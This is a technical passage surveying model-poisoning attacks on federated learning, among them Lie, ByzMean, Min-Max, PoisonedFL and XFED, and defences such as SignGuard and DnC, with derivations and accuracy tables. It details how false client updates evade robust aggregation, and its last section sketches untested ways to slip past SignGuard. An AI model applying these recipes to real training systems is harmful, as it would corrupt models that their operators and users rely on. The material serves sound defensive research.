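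SignGuard examines the signs of the updates' coordinates. The balancing updates are easier for it to detect because a shift of $2.7\sigma$ makes most of their coordinates negative.

### A later test with a quarter of clients Byzantine

Later defences have also been tested against ByzMean. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) kept the equal split and the Lie vector but raised $z$ to 0.5. A quarter of all clients were Byzantine. The server sampled 25 clients per round for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 100 per round for the other four datasets, so in a typical round the balancing updates were about 3.4 to 3.7 standard deviations from the honest mean. The table shows test accuracy on IID data for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

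| Rule | CIFAR-10, Lie | CIFAR-10, ByzMean | Fashion-MNIST, Lie | Fashion-MNIST, ByzMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.8% | 13.0% | 83.5% | 11.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.4% | 49.6% | 77.8% | 10.5% |
| Geometric median | 70.8% | 87.5% | 65.1% | 83.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 44.3% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 11.8% |
| Bulyan | 53.3% | 85.0% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

The first two rows match the prediction, and ByzMean harmed both rules more than the Lie attack did on all six datasets. The results for the geometric median do not fit the calculation of equal shifts. It withstood ByzMean much better on five datasets and equally well on the sixth, and the balance of pulls does not explain the gap.

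The results for Multi-Krum and Bulyan fit the prediction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but contradict it on the other four datasets, where ByzMean did more harm and Multi-Krum's accuracy collapsed. The repeated version of Multi-Krum described above could explain this if the server selected enough updates to include those from the balancing clients. Even without an attack, Multi-Krum was 5 points less accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 13 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, possibly because it averaged only a few updates there. That would also have excluded the balancing updates, but Xu, Zhang and Hu do not report which updates the rule selected. The attacker fraction was too high for Bulyan, which tolerates at most 24 attackers among 100 clients.

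ByzMean can control a plain average with any fraction of attackers. This also makes it effective against SparseFed, a defence that averages the updates and then discards the less important entries of the result. In tests on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer, ByzMean reduced SparseFed's accuracy to 7.4% with only 5% of clients Byzantine.

They also varied how unequal the clients' data were. Under ByzMean on CIFAR-10, the geometric median's accuracy fell from 83.5% with mildly unequal label mixes to 49.1% with very unequal ones, and Multi-Krum's fell from 74.8% to 26.3%. They don't report each setting's accuracy without an attack, so these figures combine the harm from ByzMean with the difficulty of training on unequal data.

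LASA, the defence Xu, Zhang and Hu propose, filters each layer of the network separately. It drops a client's layer if the layer's length or share of positive entries is too many standard deviations from the median client's. When they loosened the limit on the share of positive entries from one to three standard deviations, accuracy under ByzMean fell from 97.9% to 66.9% on MNIST and from 84.1% to 28.3% on FEMNIST.

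A limit of three fails because the balancing clients send identical outliers, which inflate the standard deviation that the server uses to judge them. In a typical round, 13 of the 100 clients are balancing clients and send the same vector. If a fraction $p$ of the values lies at one distant point and the rest at the median, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gap. The distant values therefore score $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 2.97 for $p = 0.13$, no matter how large the gap is.

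The limit on length was still two standard deviations in those runs, and it did not prevent the collapse. This supports Xu, Zhang and Hu's view that ByzMean's updates are about as long as honest ones and differ mainly in direction. An update more than three standard deviations from the mean can fit this description if the honest updates have a large part in common, because the shift then adds little to the total length.

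## Attacks that choose the direction or size of the shift

The Lie attack always shifts along the vector of standard deviations, by an amount that depends only on $n$ and $m$. The update still contains the whole honest gradient, and it is much closer to the honest mean than it needs to be to get past Krum or a plain average. Later attacks choose a more harmful direction, a larger shift or both. Some also need less information about the honest clients.

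### Reversing the gradient

A robust rule may guarantee that its output lies within some distance $r$ of the honest mean $g$. That does not guarantee that the next step lowers the loss. The output is certain to have a positive component along $g$ only if $r$ is smaller than $\lVert g \rVert$, which often fails late in training, when the gradient is short. Cong Xie, Koyejo and Gupta exploited this in *Fall of Empires* (2019) with an attack called inner product manipulation. Every Byzantine client sends a negative multiple of the honest mean:

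$$b = -\epsilon g, \qquad \epsilon > 0$$

The attacker tries to make the inner product of the server's output with $g$ negative, so that the step raises the loss. A plain average of all updates equals $g\,(n-m-\epsilon m)/n$, which changes sign when $\epsilon$ exceeds $(n-m)/m$. With 20% of the clients Byzantine, $\epsilon$ must exceed 4.

A much smaller multiple can defeat Krum. In the equal-distance model, where every honest update lies at distance $D$ from the mean, ten Byzantine clients out of 50 can make Krum select a false update up to $1.27D$ from the mean. If the noise is twice as long as the gradient, so that $D = 2\lVert g \rVert$, the attacker can send $-g$, which is $D$ from the mean. Krum then selects it, and the model takes a full-sized step uphill. A Lie update with $z = 0.3$ would still point mostly in the right direction.

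The geometric median resists the attack better because ten attackers can move it only $0.26D$. In the same example, it would still return about half of the correct gradient. The attack reverses the step only once the gradient is shorter than $0.26D$, so training would stall when the gradient is around that length. These calculations are illustrative, like the others in this section that use the model.

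### Optimising against a known rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the aggregation rule and looks for the false updates that move the aggregate furthest from where it would be without the attack. The paper applies this attack to four robust methods on four datasets and reports large increases in error.

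*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), which proposes a later attack, describes two versions of this one. Against Krum, each Byzantine client subtracts $\lambda s$ from its own honest update, where $s$ is a harmful direction. The attacker searches for a $\lambda$ at which Krum selects one of the false updates, then places the others close to it to improve its score.

The version for the trimmed mean treats each coordinate separately. If honest training would lower a parameter, the attacker sends values three to four standard deviations above the mean, and if honest training would raise it, equally far below. (Mouri and colleagues call the sign that determines this choice the direction of the attack, but the intervals are harmful only if it is the direction of honest training.) The server usually trims values this extreme, but, as with ByzMean's balancing updates, it then trims more honest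 values from the opposite side. If ten of 50 clients are Byzantine and the server trims ten values at each end, all ten honest values it discards lie on that side. The other 30 average about $0.42\sigma$ from the honest mean if honest values are normally distributed. No other choice of ten identical values moves this trimmed mean further.

Fang and colleagues also adapted two defences against poisoned training data, one of which worked in some cases. According to *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023), the server aggregates the updates with and without each client, compares the loss and error of the resulting models, and discards the updates that do the most harm. The server must hold test data to do this, which basic federated learning does not require.

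### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker often doesn't know the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), proposed a general framework that includes two attacks for this case. Shejwalkar's dissertation gives the details. All Byzantine clients send

$$g_m = g + \gamma p$$

where $p$ is a fixed direction and the attacker looks for the largest acceptable scale $\gamma$. Shejwalkar uses three directions:

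- The inverse standard deviation, $p = -\sigma$, gives the Lie attack, with $\gamma$ in place of $z$.
- The inverse unit vector, $p = -g/\lVert g \rVert$, gives inner product manipulation once $\gamma$ exceeds $\lVert g \rVert$.
- The inverse sign, $p = -\text{sign}(g)$, pushes every coordinate against its honest direction by the same amount.

The best direction depends on the dataset and the aggregation rule, and Shejwalkar chose among the three directions by experiment. The direction vectors differ in length, so values of $\gamma$ are comparable only within one direction.

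Min-Max takes the largest $\gamma$ at which the false update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

To find $\gamma$, the attacker tests a starting value, lowers it if the condition fails or raises it if the condition holds, and repeats, halving the step each time. If the true limit is 1 and the search starts at 1.5, it tries 1.5, 1.125, 0.94, 1.03, 0.98 and so on. In the published pseudocode, the steps can lower $\gamma$ by at most half its starting value, so a search that starts at more than twice the limit never reaches it.

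The sum of squared distances from any point to the honest updates depends only on the point's distance from their mean. Min-Sum therefore places the false update as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update. In the equal-distance model this distance is $D$, so if $p = -\sigma$, the shift is one standard deviation in every coordinate. Min-Max gives the same result. A false update shifted by $\gamma D$ is $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}\,D$ from each honest update, and two honest updates are $\sqrt{2}\,D$ apart, so the distances are equal when $\gamma = 1$.

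Either Min-Max or Min-Sum can allow the larger shift, depending on the honest updates and the attacker's direction. Min-Max allows a larger shift if, for example, the two most distant honest updates lie on opposite sides of the mean and the attacker's direction is perpendicular to both. Min-Sum can allow a larger one if a single honest client is an extreme outlier. Shejwalkar attributes the attacks' different results to Min-Max searching a much larger radius, but its radius is not always larger.

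With 20% Byzantine clients, both attacks reach a shift of about $1\sigma$, four times the $0.25\sigma$ given by the Lie formula that divides by $n-m$. The table shows how much the larger shift helps the attacks against each rule, under the same assumptions as the earlier tables for 50 clients.

| Rule | Lie, 0.25σ | Min-Max or Min-Sum, 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05σ | 0.20σ |
| Trimmed mean, ten values cut at each end | 0.08σ | 0.31σ |
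| Coordinate-wise median | about 0.2σ | about 0.3σ |
| Geometric median | 0.25σ | 0.26σ |
| Krum | 0.25σ | 1.00σ |
| Multi-Krum, 40 updates kept | 0.06σ | 0.25σ |

The larger shift is four times as effective against Krum, Multi-Krum and the plain average. It makes little difference against the geometric median, because the Lie update already moves the median almost as far as ten clients can.

### Measured gains over the Lie attack

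Shejwalkar trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 50 clients, 20% of them Byzantine. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under each attack when the attacker knew every honest update. The Fang attack and Shejwalkar's own "tailored" attack also used knowledge of the aggregation rule. Against Krum, for instance, the tailored attack uses the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects a false update.

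| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Lie | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Min-Max and Min-Sum did more harm than the Lie attack under every rule. The Fang attack did less harm than the Lie attack under every rule except Krum, even though it used knowledge of the rule. This is surprising for the trimmed mean, which the Fang attack should move as far as possible in each round. It may be because the Fang attack's direction changes from round to round, a weakness that a later attack addresses.

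The advantage of the two new attacks over the Lie attack depends on the setting. When the server sampled only ten of the 50 clients per round, the trimmed mean lost 9.3 points under the Lie attack and 9.4 under the better of the new attacks. Against Krum, the Lie attack was slightly more effective. Shejwalkar notes that many such rounds contain almost no Byzantine clients.

On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, the Lie attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. Shejwalkar attributes this to the small shift acting as a regulariser. Another explanation is that a Lie update is closer to the honest mean than the single honest update Krum would otherwise adopt. Without an attack, Krum reached only 62.1% on this task, compared with about 92% for Multi-Krum, so a less noisy gradient could improve its accuracy substantially. The Min-Max attack lowered Krum's accuracy by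 60.6 points on the same data.

Very unequal data can also protect Krum. On FEMNIST, Min-Max lowered Krum's accuracy by 0.1 points and Multi-Krum's by 79.5. According to Shejwalkar, the most distant honest updates set the attack's limit, so the false update can be far enough away for Krum to reject it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduce accuracy by 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier attacks. The largest ratios come from cases where the earlier attack had almost no effect. For example, with the median on Purchase, accuracy fell by 0.2 points under the Fang attack and by 11.0 points, or 55 times as much, under the tailored attack.

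### Divide-and-conquer filtering

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence in the same paper, divide-and-conquer (DnC). It looks for a direction in which a group of updates differs from the rest, instead of measuring distances between updates. The server

1. picks a random subset of the coordinates and subtracts the average update;
2. finds the unit vector $v$ along which the updates vary most, the top singular vector;
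3. scores each update $x_i$ by its squared projection $\langle x_i - \bar x, v \rangle^2$ and marks the highest scores for removal, a set multiple of the assumed number of attackers;
4. repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates that survived every time.

The random subsets make the computation manageable for models with many parameters. The theorem says that the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker fraction and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the updates in every direction. To meet this condition with 20% attackers, the means must be at least about $5.5\sigma$ apart. A shift of $1\sigma$ in each of 30 independent coordinates produces this distance, as does the Lie attack's shift of $0.25\sigma$ in each of 480 coordinates.

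The theorem describes distributions, however, and a server with 50 clients has only 50 samples. In the equal-distance model, the attackers' shift becomes the direction of greatest variation only if

$$z > \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With ten attackers this threshold is about 0.32, so DnC would catch Min-Max updates at $1\sigma$ but miss Lie updates at $0.25\sigma$, which could then move the average of the 40 remaining updates by about $0.06\sigma$. In Shejwalkar's measurements, DnC likewise kept many false updates only when their mean was close to the honest mean.

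On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC lost 3.0 points under the Lie attack, 3.5 under Min-Max and 4.3 under the strongest tailored attack. The best earlier defence lost 27.8 points under Min-Max. Shejwalkar also designed an attack specifically against DnC. It uses the largest shift at which DnC keeps all the false updates, and DnC lost 6.1 points under it. On the non-IID FEMNIST data, DnC withstood only attackers who did not know the honest updates.

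### One direction for the whole of training

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that the false updates in earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds. In training on MNIST with a trimmed mean, they measured the share of the false update's signs that changed from one round to the next. Under the Fang attack, this share was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, while the attack was effective. It then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

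Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random vector $s$ of plus and minus ones at the start and keeps it until training ends. Each false update in round $t$ is

$$g_m^t = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s, \qquad \lambda^t = c^t \lVert w^{t-1} - w^{t-2} \rVert$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $v^t$ is a vector of length one with no negative entries. The attacker sees only the models that the server sends out. It subtracts its own rescaled contribution from the model's last change to estimate how large honest updates are in each coordinate, and shapes $v^t$ accordingly.

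The attacker starts the factor $c^t$ at 8 and adjusts it without knowing which defence the server uses. To do this, the attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out the attack, about half would match by chance. The attacker multiplies $c^t$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5, unless the count is significantly above half at the 1% level. The test is so sensitive that in a model with 100,000 parameters, a 50.4% match is significant.

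Averaging makes the model's step much shorter than a single client's update, so a false update eight times as long as the last step may not stand out. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, about 120 genuine clients took part in each round. If their updates were pure noise of length $D$, the average would have length $D/\sqrt{120}$, and eight times that is $0.73D$. With a sixth of the clients fake and a plain average, the steps also grow by about a third per round, because the false part of each step is 8/6 times as long as the previous step.

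Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker runs fake clients, for example simulated phones on a laptop. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so 16.7% of all clients were fake, and the server sampled 10% of the clients in each round. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Lie and Min-Max attackers could read every genuine update, while the PoisonedFL attacker could read none. FLTrust is a defence in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble the server's own update.

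| Defence | No attack | Lie | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 65.4% | 55.2% | 10.0% |
| Median | 65.5% | 65.7% | 45.5% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 64.8% | 51.0% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 11.2% |

PoisonedFL reduced the model to near guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations of five datasets and nine aggregation methods. Its smallest effect was a 15.8-point loss of accuracy on Purchase with FLAME, a filter designed against backdoors. When the number of fake clients was 5% of the number of genuine ones, PoisonedFL still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. It was equally harmful whether clients' data was IID or very unequal, whereas the older attacks became weaker as honest updates grew more alike.

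Xie and colleagues measured sign changes only for the Fang attack and for MPAF, in which fake clients pull the model towards another, inaccurate model. The argument about consistency does not fit the Lie attack, which lowers every coordinate's gradient in every round yet did almost no harm in their tests. A constant direction is therefore not enough to make an attack harmful, and the size of PoisonedFL's shift must matter too.

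They also tried three defences designed against PoisonedFL. The first flags clients whose updates change sign too rarely from round to round, and the attacker evades it by flipping about 8% of the signs at random. The second flags clients whose updates are too similar, and enough random noise defeats it. The third limits the total distance the model may move during training. This lowered the error, but the error stayed high because the limit doesn't change the direction of movement.

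### Attackers that do not communicate

Most of these attacks require the Byzantine clients to exchange data or updates. XFED, the attack of Mouri and colleagues, assumes malware on separate devices that never contact each other. Each attacker trains honestly to get $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi_m = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

A variant uses the signs of $\phi$ instead. The attacker derives the scale $\mu$ from past changes in the global model to judge how large a deviation the defence will accept. For each coordinate, it takes the median change plus four times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median), and $\mu$ is the length of the resulting vector. If the changes are normally distributed around zero, each coordinate of this vector is about 2.7 standard deviations.

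In the notation of Mouri and colleagues, $\phi$ is the client's full set of new parameters. Read literally, the formula therefore shrinks every parameter by the same proportion, so XFED pulls the model towards zero much as MPAF pulls it towards an inaccurate model. This would explain why the attackers don't need to communicate with each other. They all start from the same global model, so their false updates point in nearly the same direction. An attacker can also train a false update instead of using a fixed formula. It predicts the next honest model from past global models, then fine-tunes this predicted model until it classifies badly, changing it as little as possible.

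The table shows accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with 20% of 100 clients Byzantine. Accuracy without an attack was about 95%.

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | Fang | Lie | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 14.0 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | not tested | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.4 | 7.2 |

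XFED's advantage is large against SignGuard but small or absent against the other three. Shrinking all parameters lowers the positive ones and raises the negative ones, so it may barely change the proportions of signs that SignGuard checks.

PoisonedFL did far worse here than in its own paper, where it lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on MNIST by 73 points. Mouri and colleagues say it is sensitive to its settings and does not carry over to systems where every client takes part in every round. The length of training may also matter, because the attack accumulates over rounds and their MNIST runs lasted only 275, compared with roughly 2,500 in the sign measurements of Xie and colleagues. In a test on Purchase with 10,000 clients and random sampling, PoisonedFL lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 62.2 points, slightly more than XFED did.

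The two papers also differ on FLTrust. PoisonedFL defeated it in one, but it was the most reliable defence in the other. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust if the server can collect a suitable dataset. Theirs had 100 examples, and accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the dataset more unbalanced.

### How much the attacker has to see

The objection that few real attackers could read every honest update also applies to the stronger attacks. Shejwalkar tested how much this access matters by having attackers compute $g$ and $\gamma$ from only their own clients' honest data. On CIFAR-10, the tailored attack on the trimmed mean then lowered accuracy by 45.0 points, compared with 45.8 when the attacker could read every honest update. Min-Max lowered it by 38.7 points, compared with 41.6. With IID data, an attacker that controls ten clients therefore loses little by not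 seeing the other clients' updates. On FEMNIST, access to those updates mattered much more for some rules. The tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points with access and 2.9 without it.

An attacker with only fake clients has no honest data. Xie and colleagues let such attackers reconstruct synthetic training data from the first 40 global models and build their updates from it. On MNIST with median aggregation, Min-Max then gave an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.7% without an attack and 8.5% when the attacker could read all genuine updates. PoisonedFL and XFED do not need to read all genuine updates, but each needs another kind of access. PoisonedFL's fake clients have to pass any checks the server makes on new participants, which Xie and colleagues consider harder when the clients are verified institutions such as banks and hospitals. XFED needs malware that can alter updates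 on a large share of real devices.

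## SignGuard: filtering updates by length and sign

The Lie update gets past Krum because it is closer to the honest mean than the honest updates are. SignGuard, which Xu and colleagues proposed in the same paper as ByzMean, instead counts how many coordinates of an update are positive and how many are negative. If most coordinates are close to zero, subtracting a small amount from each changes these counts greatly. The idea came partly from signSGD, in which clients send only the signs of their gradients and the model still trains with little loss of accuracy.

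### The algorithm

In each round, the server takes the following steps.

1. It computes the length (norm) of every update and the median length $M$. It keeps the updates whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times $M$.
2. It picks 10% of the coordinates at random and computes the shares of positive, negative and zero values in each update.
3. It groups the updates by these three shares and keeps the largest group.
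4. It takes the set $S$ of updates that passed both tests, shortens any that are longer than $M$, and averages them:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} g^{(i)} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert g^{(i)} \rVert}\right)$$

The lower limit on length is loose because a very short update does little harm. The server groups the updates with Mean-Shift, a clustering algorithm that repeatedly moves each point to the average of the points within a certain radius. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. The server therefore does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, which helps if the attacker sends several kinds of false update. Xu and colleagues consider a simpler algorithm with two clusters sufficient if all Byzantine clients send the same vector.

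Unlike Krum, SignGuard does not need to know how many clients are Byzantine, as long as most are honest. It also needs no clean dataset or record of what each client sent earlier. Xu and colleagues even assume that updates reach the server anonymously. But the server must see each update separately, so unlike RFA, SignGuard cannot run on secure sums.

A length test alone would miss some crude attacks. *PoCQ* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated learning without a central server, notes that reversing an update leaves its length unchanged, while adding random noise makes it longer without systematically changing its direction. Multi-Krum ranks updates by a single score, and it kept more than 92% accuracy under both attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests of Xu and colleagues. *PoCQ*'s conclusion that no single statistic detects both attacks is therefore too strong.

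### Why the Lie update stands out

In an honest update, coordinate $j$ is the mean $\mu_j$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. If $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ is close to zero, the noise determines the sign, and the coordinate is positive about half the time. In the Lie update, coordinate $j$ is $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$ with no added noise, so it is positive only if $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ exceeds $z$.

Suppose, for example, that the ratios $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ are normally distributed over the coordinates, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The noise in an honest update is then five times as long as the mean gradient. With 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and $z = 0.3$, the updates have the following properties.

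| Update | Length, relative to the median | Positive coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 50% |
| Lie, or ByzMean target client | 0.35 | 7% |
| ByzMean balancing client (2.7σ) | 2.65 | almost none |

All three pass the length test, but the sign counts separate them clearly. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the server counts the signs of roughly 1.1 million. If the coordinates were independent, the honest share would vary by only about 0.05 percentage points between clients. Real coordinates are correlated, so the variation is larger, but it is still much smaller than the gap of 43 points. Even a shift of $0.08\sigma$, the value from the Lie formula with five attackers out of 50, would lower the positive share to 34%. Having many parameters helps the attacker against Krum because it puts honest updates far apart, but it helps a server running SignGuard because it makes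 the shares more precise.

The test is less sensitive when the gradient is strong compared with the noise. If the ratios had a standard deviation of 1, the Lie update at $z = 0.3$ would still be 38% positive. The attack would also do less harm, since it would reverse fewer signs.

ByzMean's balancing clients show why SignGuard needs the sign test as well as the length test. With eight or fewer attackers out of 50, split equally, the balancing updates are more than three times the median length, so the length test removes them. With ten attackers, they are just inside the limit, and only the sign test can catch them. If that test missed them, SignGuard's last step would still shorten each balancing update to the median length. This would reduce the update's shift from $2.7\sigma$ to about $1.0\sigma$, and ByzMean would move the average by $0.13\sigma$ instead of $0.30\sigma$.

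### The Sim and Dist variants

Counting signs cannot reveal a reversed update if half of its coordinates are positive and half are negative, because reversal leaves those shares unchanged. Xu and colleagues observed that the gradients of ResNet-18 are balanced in this way, so they added a fourth number to the three shares before clustering. SignGuard-Sim adds the cosine similarity between the update and a reference gradient, and SignGuard-Dist adds the Euclidean distance between them.

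The server does not know the correct gradient, so it has to approximate this comparison. It can compare each update with all the others and take the median similarity, or it can use its own aggregated gradient from the previous round, which takes less computation. Xu and colleagues found that the extra number can also cause the filter to make mistakes, because well-designed false updates score well on similarity and distance. They left finding a more reliable measure as an open problem.

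### Which updates the filters kept

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the share of updates that passed the filters. The data were IID, and ten of the 50 clients were Byzantine.

| Attack | SignGuard: honest kept | SignGuard: malicious kept | Sim: honest kept | Sim: malicious kept | Dist: honest kept | Dist: malicious kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 95% | 0% | 77% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
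| ByzMean | 96% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 93% | 0.03% |
| Min-Max | 97% | 0% | 79% | 0.03% | 91% | 0.09% |
| Min-Sum | 96% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| Sign flipping | 69% | 39% | 76% | 10% | 76% | 24% |

Plain SignGuard removed every false update in the four elaborate attacks but let through 39% of the reversed updates. In an average round, it kept about 27 honest updates and four reversed ones, so roughly an eighth of the updates it kept were reversed. It also discarded nearly a third of the honest updates. In some rounds, the clustering must have split the honest group or chosen the wrong cluster, because the filter would have kept about 95% of the honest updates if every round had either separated the two groups correctly or not separated them at all.

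With the similarity measure, the share of reversed updates that passed the filter fell to 10%, and accuracy under sign flipping rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. However, SignGuard-Sim discards more than a fifth of the honest updates under every attack. This does little harm when the data is IID, because the remaining clients hold similar examples, but with non-IID data the discarded clients might be the only ones with certain kinds of examples.

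Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who randomly chose an attack, or no attack, in each epoch. With SignGuard, accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack, while it fluctuated widely under the other defences. This is good evidence that the filters do not depend on the attack staying the same. But the attacker chose from a fixed list and did not design any update to pass the filters.

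### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues ran SignGuard-Sim on CIFAR-10 with some of its three components switched off to separate their effects. The "reversed and enlarged" attack multiplies the flipped gradient by 3, the upper limit of the length test, or by 100 if nothing limits the length.

| Active components | Random noise | Reversed and enlarged | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length test | 47.41% | 44.48% | 56.74% |
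| Clustering | 88.43% | 25.29% | 88.18% |
| Shortening | 55.27% | 54.29% | 45.98% |
| Length test and clustering | 93.17% | 92.43% | 93.21% |
| Clustering and shortening | 93.11% | 93.02% | 93.17% |
| All three | 92.76% | 93.16% | 92.40% |

Clustering provides most of the protection against the Lie attack. The length test alone left accuracy about where plain averaging did, as expected if the Lie update passes the test. But clustering alone was not safe, because even a few gradients enlarged a hundredfold ruined the model when it missed them. Combining clustering with either limit on length was enough against all three attacks, and adding the other limit brought no consistent gain.

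Adding the length test to clustering raised accuracy under the Lie attack by five points. This is hard to explain, because the test should let Lie updates through and had almost no effect on its own. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

The Lie attack did more damage with shortening alone than with plain averaging. This may be because shortening affects the longer half of the honest updates but leaves the Lie updates, which are shorter than the median, at full length.

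### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how well training with SignGuard converges. Let $\beta$ be the attacker fraction, and suppose that the false updates that pass the filters in any round make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of all clients. The theorem assumes that the error of SignGuard's output $\hat g$, compared with the honest average $\bar g$, is limited by

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - \bar g \rVert\right)^2 \le c\,\delta\, \sup_{i,j}\, \mathbb{E}\lVert g^{(i)} - g^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

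where $i$ and $j$ are honest clients and $c$ is a constant. It also assumes that the output has bounded variance. If the loss $F$ is smooth with constant $\ell$ and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then over $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla F(x_t) \rVert^2 \le \frac{2(F(x_0) - F^*)}{\eta T} + 2\ell\eta\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

$$\Delta_2 = \kappa^2 \cdot \frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)^2} + 4c\,(\kappa^2 + \sigma^2)\,\sqrt{\delta}$$

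Here $F^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in a client's whole gradient, and $\kappa^2$ bounds the squared distance between one client's true gradient and the overall one. The second term contains $\Delta_1$, which combines several kinds of noise. More rounds reduce the first term and a smaller step size reduces the second, but neither reduces $\Delta_2$.

With IID data, $\kappa$ is zero, so $\Delta_2$ vanishes if no false update passes. With non-IID data, an error remains even if the filters are perfect, up to $0.31\kappa^2$ when 20% of clients are Byzantine and $1.11\kappa^2$ when 40% are. This error remains because the theorem measures success on the data of all $n$ clients, including those the attacker controls, and a server that rejects the Byzantine clients cannot learn from their data. It would disappear if the aim were only to fit the honest clients' data.

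The theorem covers any rule that meets its assumption on the error, and does not depend on SignGuard's use of signs or clusters. Xu and colleagues do not prove that SignGuard meets this assumption, and strictly it does not. If $\delta$ is zero, the assumption requires the output to equal the honest average exactly, but SignGuard discards some honest updates and shortens others.

No choice of settings can guarantee that $\delta$ is zero. SignGuard treats updates as anonymous, so the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for rules without memory applies to it. On some training problems, an attacker can therefore cause an error that more rounds do not remove.

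Non-IID data also make the assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are Byzantine and send identical updates, while the updates from the 30 honest clients form two clusters of 15 because their data differ. The attacker's updates then form the largest cluster, so SignGuard discards every honest update even though most clients are honest. Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard-Sim at three levels of label skew across clients and report that it still worked well, so such splits were probably rare in their experiments.

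### Attacks that leave the counts alone

The simplest way to evade the sign test is to shift half of the coordinates up and the other half down. In the numerical example above, an update with coordinates $\mu_j \pm 0.3\sigma_j$, where the signs are chosen at random once and kept for all rounds, would be 50% positive. It would have the same length and distance from the mean as the Lie update, so it would pass both tests of plain SignGuard. SignGuard-Sim might still catch it, because its clustering separates updates that are too similar to the mean gradient as well as those that are too different. This update's similarity would be about 0.55, against 0.20 for an honest update. An attacker could avoid this by adding random noise until the similarity matches that of an honest update.

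SignGuard averages the updates that pass its filters, so an attacker whose updates pass still does not control the result. If 10 of 50 clients were malicious and passed the filters, they would shift each coordinate by $0.06\sigma$, the same as with no defence.

SignGuard should also miss a large change to a single coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues used such a change against Krum, and the same reasoning applies to SignGuard. If the attacker's ten clients send the honest mean with one coordinate shifted by the typical distance between an honest update and the mean, their updates match the honest ones in length, sign counts, similarity and distance. In a model with 80,000 parameters, this would move the average by about 57 standard deviations in that coordinate. Neither this attack nor the previous one comes from a published test of SignGuard.

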